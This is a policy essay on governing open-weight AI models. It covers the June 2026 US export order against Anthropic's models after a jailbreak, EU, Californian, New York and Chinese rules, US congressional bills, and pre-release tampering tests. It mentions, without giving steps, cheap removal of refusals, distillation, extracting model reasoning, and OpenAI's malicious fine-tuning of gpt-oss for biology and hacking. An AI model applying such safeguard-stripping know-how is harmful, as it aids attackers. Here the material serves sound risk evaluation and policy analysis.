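Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but on May 13 the bureau, by then under President Trump, announced it was rescinding the rule. Sources differ on whether it completed the process. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded. A year after the announcement, Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, described 4E091 as "currently not enforced". The bureau seems to have told its staff to stop enforcing the rule without publishing a formal repeal. In practice nobody needs a licence under 4E091, though a future administration might be able to revive the rule more quickly than it could write a new one.

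### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's hosted model Claude Fable 5. The jailbreak might have helped attackers use the model for hacking. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Trump administration about it, according to Reddie. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the related model Mythos 5. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

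Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone the same day. It called the order disproportionate and said the jailbreak also worked on models that had been on the market for months. Lawfare describes the order as the first US export control on a model rather than on chips. That is correct if one leaves out the Diffusion Rule, which also covered models but was never enforced.

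Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners", including major American companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again. They and Anthropic could also give their foreign employees access. On June 30, the department lifted the restrictions on both models after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic had agreed to add safeguards.

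Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, had already gone to court. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have shut them out even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. On June 23 the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other claims that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, and *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (MLex, 2026) summarises its legal claims.

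No court appears to have ruled on the case. The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which resolved most of the company's complaint. Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules was weakened in a similar way when officials loosened the rules before an appeals court could rehear the case. The legal question may well return. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

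### Is answering a prompt an export?

Fable 5's weights stayed on Anthropic's servers throughout. A foreign customer sent a question and received an answer. The order was lawful only if providing such access counts as exporting the model, and the Harvard Law Review essay expresses doubt that it does.

The bureau had sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which it can use to tell a particular company confidentially that a transaction now needs a licence. The bureau cited a provision on military intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. But the order covered all foreign nationals and did not explain which military intelligence uses the models served.

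For foreigners inside the United States, the bureau relied on "deemed exports". Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An Anthropic engineer who handles the weights probably receives the technology, but a customer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. In 2016 the bureau said that potential access to technology was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

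Commerce could answer that customers can copy a model through distillation. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, which a skilled programmer can sometimes do, slowly and imperfectly. The regulations still do not treat giving a foreigner object code inside the United States as a deemed export, so it would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly.

That reply seems strong for ordinary customers but weaker for a company that sends millions of questions to copy the model, because that company is trying to extract the technology and may largely succeed. An order naming suspected distillers would have been easier to defend than one covering every foreigner, including Legion's programmers in Canada.

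Another theory applies the controls to individual answers. Just Security argues that an answer, whether a person or a model wrote it, can be controlled technical data if it contains information needed to make a weapon or another controlled item. On that view, Anthropic might need a licence to give a foreigner detailed instructions for making a missile part. But the June order required a licence for the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled information in their answers.

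The essay also considers the president's emergency economic powers, which the Treasury uses for sanctions. They cover more kinds of transaction than the export regulations, and the Treasury has already used them to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the use of those powers against "informational materials", and Legion argued that the models and their answers qualify. The essay concludes that no single body of law clearly supports what Commerce did.

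### Why the order could not have recalled published weights

The order, doubtful or not, took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled all public access to both models. The government had to write to only one company, and anyone could check compliance by trying to log in.

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights at the beginning of June, the same letter could have forced the company to close its own service and delete its download page, but everyone who had saved a copy could have kept using it. An "is informed" letter binds only the company that receives it, so the bureau would have had to find and write to the other holders, many of them beyond its jurisdiction. The publication exclusion would probably also have put the weights outside the export regulations.

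According to Lawfare, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after the order, under a licence that let anyone download and reuse it. Hugging Face's investigators ran the model on their own machines in July, so officials in Washington could not have switched it off.

The order also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models that no government can withdraw. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering frontier ability "without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open-weight models to customers around the world who wanted to control their own systems. Both companies had products to sell, but the shutdown had shown that the risk was real.

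Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the government struggled to maintain the order because comparable abilities were available elsewhere. That may be true of other companies' hosted models, but it is less convincing for open models, since GLM-5.2 was still months behind the best closed models at hacking. The order also cut off American customers from a product the government wanted to keep from foreigners, which probably mattered at least as much.

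### Where export controls can still work

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, draws a general rule from the June episode in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). He accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints", places where one party can cut off something that others need. Whether he is right depends on how well governments can control those places before a model's weights become public.

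Chips are the most obvious candidate for trade controls, because few companies make the best ones. Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on physical goods have historically worked far better than controls on software and data.

Even so, companies can get around chip controls. The bureau wrote in the Diffusion Rule that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover. A company that can't import chips may also be able to rent them in a foreign data centre. The controls are also of little use if the government keeps changing its mind about them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes growing interest in Congress in restricting remote use of chips in January 2026, the same month the government reopened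 a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had used Nvidia chips to develop Kimi K3 in breach of the export controls. As of late July, neither company had publicly responded, according to *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). If Kratsios is right, the controls applied to Moonshot but did not stop it from building a leading model.

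The best evidence for Khawam's view came in November. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reports that chip restrictions and defences against distillation may delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 until 2027. Moonshot estimated that the time between its major releases could double. These are forecasts, and a company may prefer to blame US restrictions for a delay with other causes. But even a delay of a few months would give defenders more time to prepare. Just Security takes a similar view of export controls in general. It accepts that they raise costs and slow competitors down, but doubts that they can determine who leads in AI.

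Trade controls could also target access to American models, which Chinese laboratories allegedly use for distillation. So far, companies have done more to restrict this access than the government has. In October, Anthropic stopped customers from editing earlier conversation records in ways that helped them extract the model's reasoning (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The government could add a licence requirement for named laboratories, but this would raise the same dispute about whether access is an export. Enforcement would also depend on hosted services identifying customers who use false accounts.

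A control could reach the weights directly only before an American developer publishes them. The bureau has not tried to require an export licence for publication, and doing so would revive the prior-restraint problem of the encryption cases. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that a publisher would have to check everyone who downloaded the model, which would end open access, and that the control would do little about misuse inside the United States.

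Khawam's claim therefore holds for chips, though some get past the controls, and possibly for access to closed models. These controls can slow the development of the next model, but they don't affect the copies of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 that people already have.

### Restricting models published in China

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and claimed that only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall. Chinese open models were already gaining users abroad, which worried Washington, as Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports. On July 20 Axios revealed that officials were again considering restrictions. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the aim as making Chinese models harder for American companies to use, without necessarily banning them. A Chinese-language account, 华侨网's *下黑手！Kimi K3发布后，美国政府被曝考虑对中国AI模型实施限制措施* (2026), gives the fullest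 list of what officials had considered since 2025:

- putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements
- official warnings about Chinese laboratories from the NSA and the White House cyber director
- an executive order allowing American companies to use Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for data leaks
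- rules against Chinese open models under the government's powers over technology supply chains, which Commerce drafted and other officials halted because they feared harm to innovation

The Entity List may be a poor fit because it mainly restricts what people may supply to a listed company. It might not stop an American from downloading a public file. Listing Moonshot would do more to disrupt business dealings with the company, though lawyers might still advise clients to avoid its models.

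The supply-chain powers look more suitable. The Harvard Law Review essay found them a bad basis for the June order because they concern technology coming into the country and require officials to identify a foreign adversary. Chinese weights entering the United States come much closer to meeting both conditions. But these powers rest on the same emergency law that protects informational materials, so a ban on downloading could be challenged with a version of Legion's argument.

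Whatever the legal basis, officials would have to decide which danger they want to reduce. A Chinese model might contain hidden flaws that harm the organisation using it, or its hosted version might send sensitive data to China. Restricting use can reduce those risks, although a downloaded copy running on a company's own machines need not send data anywhere. But a ban would not stop criminals from using the model to attack others, because they would ignore it, and those outside the United States would not be breaking it.

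| Restriction | What it could reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on government purchase and use | Official systems and contractors, which the government can inspect | Everyone else |
| Ban on hosting by American companies | Most Americans who need rented computers to run the largest models | Foreign hosts, and people who run a copy themselves |
| Ban on business use | Large companies with auditors and legal departments | Altered copies under new names, and companies abroad |
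| Ban on downloading or private use | Mainly people who want to obey the law | Existing copies, and use on private machines that nobody can see |

A ban on government purchase meets the four conditions most easily, provided its purpose is to protect government systems. Lawfare reports that Congress's defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Seven senators have also urged Commerce to scrutinise Chinese models, citing the multibillion-dollar programme to remove Huawei's equipment from American telephone networks. That comparison suits a ban on official use better than a general ban, because inspectors can't find every copy of a file the way they can find antennas on masts. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, likewise concludes that downloadable weights could make an outright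 ban nearly impossible to enforce.

Lawful users would bear most of the burden. American researchers would lose models that their foreign colleagues could still study, and small companies would lose a cheap alternative to hosted services. For companies that could not take the risk, a rule making them liable for leaks might work much like a ban, even when a model was safe to use.

Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic competes with those models, but both companies objected to blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a ban on use by American businesses would do nothing about his greatest fear, that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military dominance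 or repression.

The government has not adopted a general ban. Zhou reports that by mid-October it had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on the practice. It was relying on companies' technical defences, limits on government purchasing and support for American open models. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Hedlin wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority, which would give businesses an alternative to Chinese models without cutting off their access to those models.

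People can oppose a ban on open models and still support applying safety law to them. Tech Policy Press calls bans on open models, foreign or domestic, "a terrible idea", but criticises the industry's campaign for implying that these models should be exempt from risk rules. It argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they later publish the weights.

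## What do today's AI laws require of open-weight developers?

The main AI laws of the European Union, California and New York all cover developers that publish weights, and none of them bans publication. They require a developer to assess a model's dangers, explain its precautions and report serious incidents. A developer can do most of this before release. Reporting incidents gets much harder once other people run the model on their own machines, and a regulator's order to recall a model would have little effect on copies already downloaded. Three proposals in the US Congress would go further and let the government block a release.

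### Europe's exemption for open models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and for the products companies build on them. Article 53 puts four duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market, even free of charge. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation ready for regulators
- give information about the model to companies that build on it
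- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties if their licence lets anyone access, use, change and pass on the model, and if they publish the weights with information about the architecture and how to use the model. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, interpreted the conditions strictly in its July 2025 guidelines. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or requires very large companies to ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licences require such permission for any company with more than 700 million monthly users, so one of the best-known families of open-weight models would not qualify.

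The exemption from documentation requirements makes sense because anyone who can download a model can learn much of what the documentation would contain. They can't determine the training data from the weights, so the copyright policy and the data summary are still required.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes such risk when a developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train the model, and the Commission can add models trained with less computation to the list. Publishing such a model makes it easier to inspect but does not make it less useful to an attacker, and according to the Act's preamble, an open licence is not a sufficient reason to exempt it from the rules.

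A threshold based on training computation can miss capable open models. Training computation is commonly estimated as six times the number of weights active at each step, times the number of word fragments in the training text. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model of December 2024 gives 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion fragments, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. One of the most influential open releases of its time therefore used about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the 10^26 that American legislators have chosen. Distillation could also keep later models below these thresholds.

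### Europe's rules for the most capable models

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. According to the preamble, early notice is especially important for models due for open release, because the company may find it harder to comply after release.

Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and tampering. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other means. Meta refused to sign. Özcan and colleagues reported that the French open-weight developer Mistral had committed to the Code.

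A company that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a framework for managing risk and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model around the time of its release. It promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model, whereas Zimmermann would have needed a licence to export PGP.

Several of the Code's measures change when a developer publishes a model's weights. The security commitment lasts only until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and it doesn't apply to a model weaker than one the public can already download. Safeguards have to suit the planned release method, and one of the Code's examples is a form of staged release in which the developer withholds the weights at first. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges that open models are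 hard to monitor and encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users.

Incident reporting works less well for open-weight models. The Code gives a company two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, to report an incident after learning that its model was involved. A company that hosts its model may learn this from its own logs, but an open-weight developer has to rely on news reports, public forums, researchers and whatever users choose to tell it. It can comply fully and still miss most incidents, because it has to report only those it learns about.

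The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, but providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test models and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Open-weight models are easier to test because officials can download the weights.

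The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power depends on the kind of control that a hosting company has, and it does not affect copies that other people have saved.

The EU's rules can also be hard to enforce against foreign developers. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there before putting a model with systemic risk on the market. This gives the Commission a point of contact, but it would still have difficulty collecting a fine from a laboratory in Beijing with few assets in Europe.

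The guidelines also let a developer avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU in its licence. A European company that builds the model into a product then becomes the model's provider instead. The developer can still publish the model worldwide, but the duty to test it falls on a customer who had no say in the training and can't stop the release.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the EU rules, someone who modifies a model can also become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's guidelines apply this when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A company that passes this threshold when modifying a model with systemic risk takes on the Article 55 duties for its new version. The Commission expected few modifications to pass it.

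The computing threshold at which a modifier counts as a provider is far too high to catch tampering. For a model trained with 10^25 calculations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. Researchers have removed a model's refusals for a few hundred dollars. At about $3 an hour for a high-end chip, $300 buys 100 hours, or roughly 10^20 calculations. A modifier could spend ten thousand times as much and still fall below the threshold.

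The amount of computing a company uses to modify a model is a reasonable measure of how much it has added, and a hospital that trains a model to write discharge letters should not need a safety department. But it is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the model has become. The original developer remains responsible for the version it published, but under the Act's rules for models, there may be nobody responsible for the altered version.

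### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations. By the time it releases the model, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and the limits on them. A developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

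The law treats publishing weights as a release because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which fits a download better than a hosted service. The framework only has to cover the security of "unreleased" weights, so developers don't have to secure weights they have already published.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows how a shutdown requirement can go wrong for open-weight models. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Open-source developers objected that they couldn't do this, so legislators narrowed the duty to copies under the developer's control. The amendment made the duty possible to fulfil but removed most of its value for open weights. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement.

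Its rules on incidents still fit hosted models better. According to the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, a reportable incident includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a model's weights that results in death or injury. That makes sense when weights are secret, but if the developer has published them under a licence that allows any change, a criminal who removes the safeguards has not made an unauthorized modification. A resulting death might still be reportable under other parts of the definition, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, but the developer would have to learn of it before it could report it.

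The definition of catastrophic risk also matters for open weights because it excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a rival's open-weight model that would give them. This is stricter than a marginal-risk test, which would also count the rival model. It stops developers from using each open release to justify the next, but it may also hold a company responsible for a danger that its own restraint would hardly reduce.

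Advocates of stronger rules complain that nobody checks whether companies follow their frameworks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough." The complaint about checking applies less to claims about an open-weight model's behaviour, because outsiders can repeat the tests, but they still can't see whether the company followed its own procedure when deciding to publish the model.

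PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (December 2026) reported that California legislators want to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. An auditor could see test results before publication, while the company can still change its mind.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's first version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended law drops this ban. It largely follows California's law, but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days, and creates a state office to oversee developers. The shorter deadline makes little difference to an open-weight developer that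 hears of an incident months late.

Illinois has moved in the same direction. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a frontier safety bill passed there in the few weeks before the draft of the federal Great American AI Act appeared in June 2026.

### The White House accord

At the federal level, companies have so far made only voluntary safety commitments, which they gave President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters named six companies that had agreed to do so: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

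Several of these companies have published open weights, and an auditor could usefully examine their plans before the next release. But the list omits Amazon, whose Ergo is the best American open-weight model, and the Chinese laboratories that lead the field. The companies' promises are also not legally binding, though breaking one may anger the White House.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and least prescriptive of the three proposals before Congress. It grew out of the much broader Great American AI Act, which drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees.

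The blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes a bill that is "a visibility bill at heart" and places more duties on larger companies. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations must publish reports and disclose incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. If a company has more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside organisation must assess whether its precautions are adequate. A laboratory that spends less can still publish a frontier model, so some open-weight developers would avoid this outside assessment, the bill's most demanding check.

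The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), addresses published weights more directly than California's law does. It defines "deploy" in nearly the same way, but also lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Under the bill, a company that offered a hosted model first and published its weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, would probably have to reassess the model before publishing the weights and disclose the result. This is sensible because a model that is safe enough behind filters may not be safe without them. The Commerce Department would decide which changes count as substantial modifications.

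The bill would also require companies to weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risks. An open-weight developer could therefore argue that wider research and cheaper access justify some added risk.

Other parts of the July text fit published weights poorly. It defines any "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt. If a developer's licence forbids removing safeguards, every user who removes them might create a reportable incident, and thousands could do so without the developer's knowledge. If the licence allows all changes, no change would be unauthorised. A developer could therefore have fewer incidents to report if it asked less of its users. Limiting the clause to "nonpublic" weights, as the bill's security requirement already does, would solve the problem.

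*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) also describes an emergency power. If the Commerce Secretary finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use by the company that made it. Such an order could stop a company that was about to publish a model, but an order issued a day after publication would have the same limits that the June order against Anthropic would have had if Fable 5 had been open.

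In July, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promoted the bill as a uniform standard in place of differing state rules, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version would leave stronger state laws in place and set no binding federal safety standards, and that Obernolte has not formally joined it.

### The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

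Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The requirement would apply at the right time, while the developer still has sole control of the weights. Of the proposals, it is the most like the encryption licences, and the one an open-weight developer would have the best grounds to challenge as a prior restraint if a court accepted that weights are speech.

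Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for some of their models' actions.

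Supporters of open models mainly object that this combination would end open release at the frontier. That depends largely on standards that nobody has written yet. If evaluators test a model with its refusals intact, an open-weight model could pass as easily as a hosted one. If they test it after an attacker has fine-tuned it, which is the realistic test for a public download, a model with serious hacking or biological capabilities might fail however careful its developer had been. The company could then offer the model as a hosted service but could not publish its weights. Liability for what other people do with a model would further discourage open release.

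The sponsors' main public statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), doesn't mention open weights. In the statement, Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted" at models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and Maloy says companies should show they have "done their homework" before wide use. Both remarks are compatible with open release of most models, but neither specifies the standard a developer's weights would have to meet. Beyer invited further comments on the text, so the sponsors could still add a standard.

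Most of the draft would not take effect until 18 months after enactment. Open models currently trail closed ones by a few months, so models much more capable than today's best would probably be available for download by then. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, so it is the part most likely to affect the next generation of open-weight models.

Senate leaders are negotiating another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Prompt court review is one of the safeguards that judges found missing from the encryption licences. Unlike the three published proposals, this bill would override state AI laws. The Manhattan Institute,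 a conservative think tank, instead wants Congress to give developers of open models a legal safe harbour. Its case, in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, begins from the fact that Chinese laboratories have become the world's default source of open weights.

### China

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which have been in force since August 2023 and cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. These companies must use lawful training data, stop illegal output and retrain the model if necessary. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Özcan and colleagues observe that the measures apply to both open and closed models, but focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for dangerous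 abilities.

These duties attach to a service, so they work well against hosts. Moonshot is responsible for its Kimi app, and any Chinese company that downloads an open model and offers it to the public is responsible for the service it runs. The measures exempt development that does not lead to a public service in mainland China. Publishing weights for people abroad therefore seems to be exempt, although that is how most foreign users get Chinese models. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content, but a laboratory can't make people who download its model keep labeling the output.

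China's guidance covers open models more specifically. The national standards committee TC260 issues the AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026 and has no legal force. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee advises developers and open-source communities to work together on rules for disclosing risks, listing prohibited uses and clarifying who is responsible for security. A developer can disclose risks and list prohibited uses when it publishes a model, but it cannot enforce the list.

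Their own framework, which the open-weight developer Z.ai co-wrote, addresses the problem of control more directly by identifying which protocols in an existing Chinese safety set depend on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or reverse a release. For open weights, it proposes substitutes that work without such control, including starting extra precautions at a lower level of dangerous ability. These measures are voluntary, and Z.ai could drop them without breaking Chinese law.

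The table shows where each regime stood in early December 2026.

| Regime | Main duty | Does it cover open weights? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Yes, but qualifying open-source models are exempt from the documentation | Yes; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Test models with systemic risk, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Yes, with no open-source exemption | Yes; enforceable since August 2026 |
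| EU Code of Practice | A detailed way to meet Articles 53 and 55 | Yes; security duties end when the weights become public | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and incidents | Yes; publishing weights counts as release | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with 72 hours to report incidents | Yes, on similar terms | From January 1, 2027 |
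| White House accord | Safety commitments, including outside auditors | Only for companies that take part | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Reports and audits; outside assessment of the largest developers | Yes; in the July text, releasing weights can require a new risk assessment | No; bill |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Approval would come before publication | No; bill |
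| SAFE AI Act | Meet federal standards and admit government evaluators | Depends on standards still to be written | No; discussion draft |
| China's Interim Measures | Control content, register and assess public services | Yes, when someone offers the model as a service in mainland China | Yes, since August 2023 |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Disclose risks, define prohibited uses and responsibilities | Yes, as advice | Voluntary |

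## What can be required before the weights are published?

Under the European, Californian and New York laws, developers of the most capable models are expected to assess the risks around the time of release. Anyone can alter an open-weight model's weights after publication, so testing only the released version can miss what an attacker could do with an altered one.

### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

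Developers of open-weight models have often reported how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, shows how little such reports can prove. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the release version scored about zero because it always refused. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it beat human experts' estimated score of 20 percent.

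To help decide whether to publish gpt-oss, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with the model's weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

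They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with leading open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how relevant to biological threats | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
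| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

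The extra training helped much more in biology than in hacking. On the professional hacking puzzles, the gain was within the margin of error. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

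Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available in open models without substantially advancing it. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The rival open models had not been given the same extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. Other weaknesses may have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training data was limited and included no newly discovered flaws in real software, and most of the tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. OpenAI was also evaluating its own model.

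### How much testing to require

Few developers go this far. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluation practices suited to the particular risks of open weights and reviews 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the practices it checked, and most met none. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* likewise describes a large gap between research on tampering tests and developers' use of them, even though a realistic assessment requires testers to have access to the weights.

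Cost is one obstacle to making such tests compulsory, since a university that publishes a small model can't spend a million dollars attacking it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests moving to more demanding tests when early ones are inconclusive or point to higher risk. A law following this approach could require every covered developer to test a copy of its model with the refusals removed, which costs little to make. It could then require the full simulated attack only if that copy performs nearly as well as the best open models in a dangerous field.

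The result also depends on what kind of attacker the testers assume. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing likely misusers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and time. Developers would fix these assumptions before testing, as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. Otherwise a company could see a worrying result and then decide that no realistic attacker would have had the budget.

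Attacker profiles can mislead testers who consider each attacker separately. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for people who couldn't have removed them. Testers should therefore assume that someone competent has already removed the refusals, even when the profile is of a novice. The novice's other limits, such as not having a laboratory, still matter.

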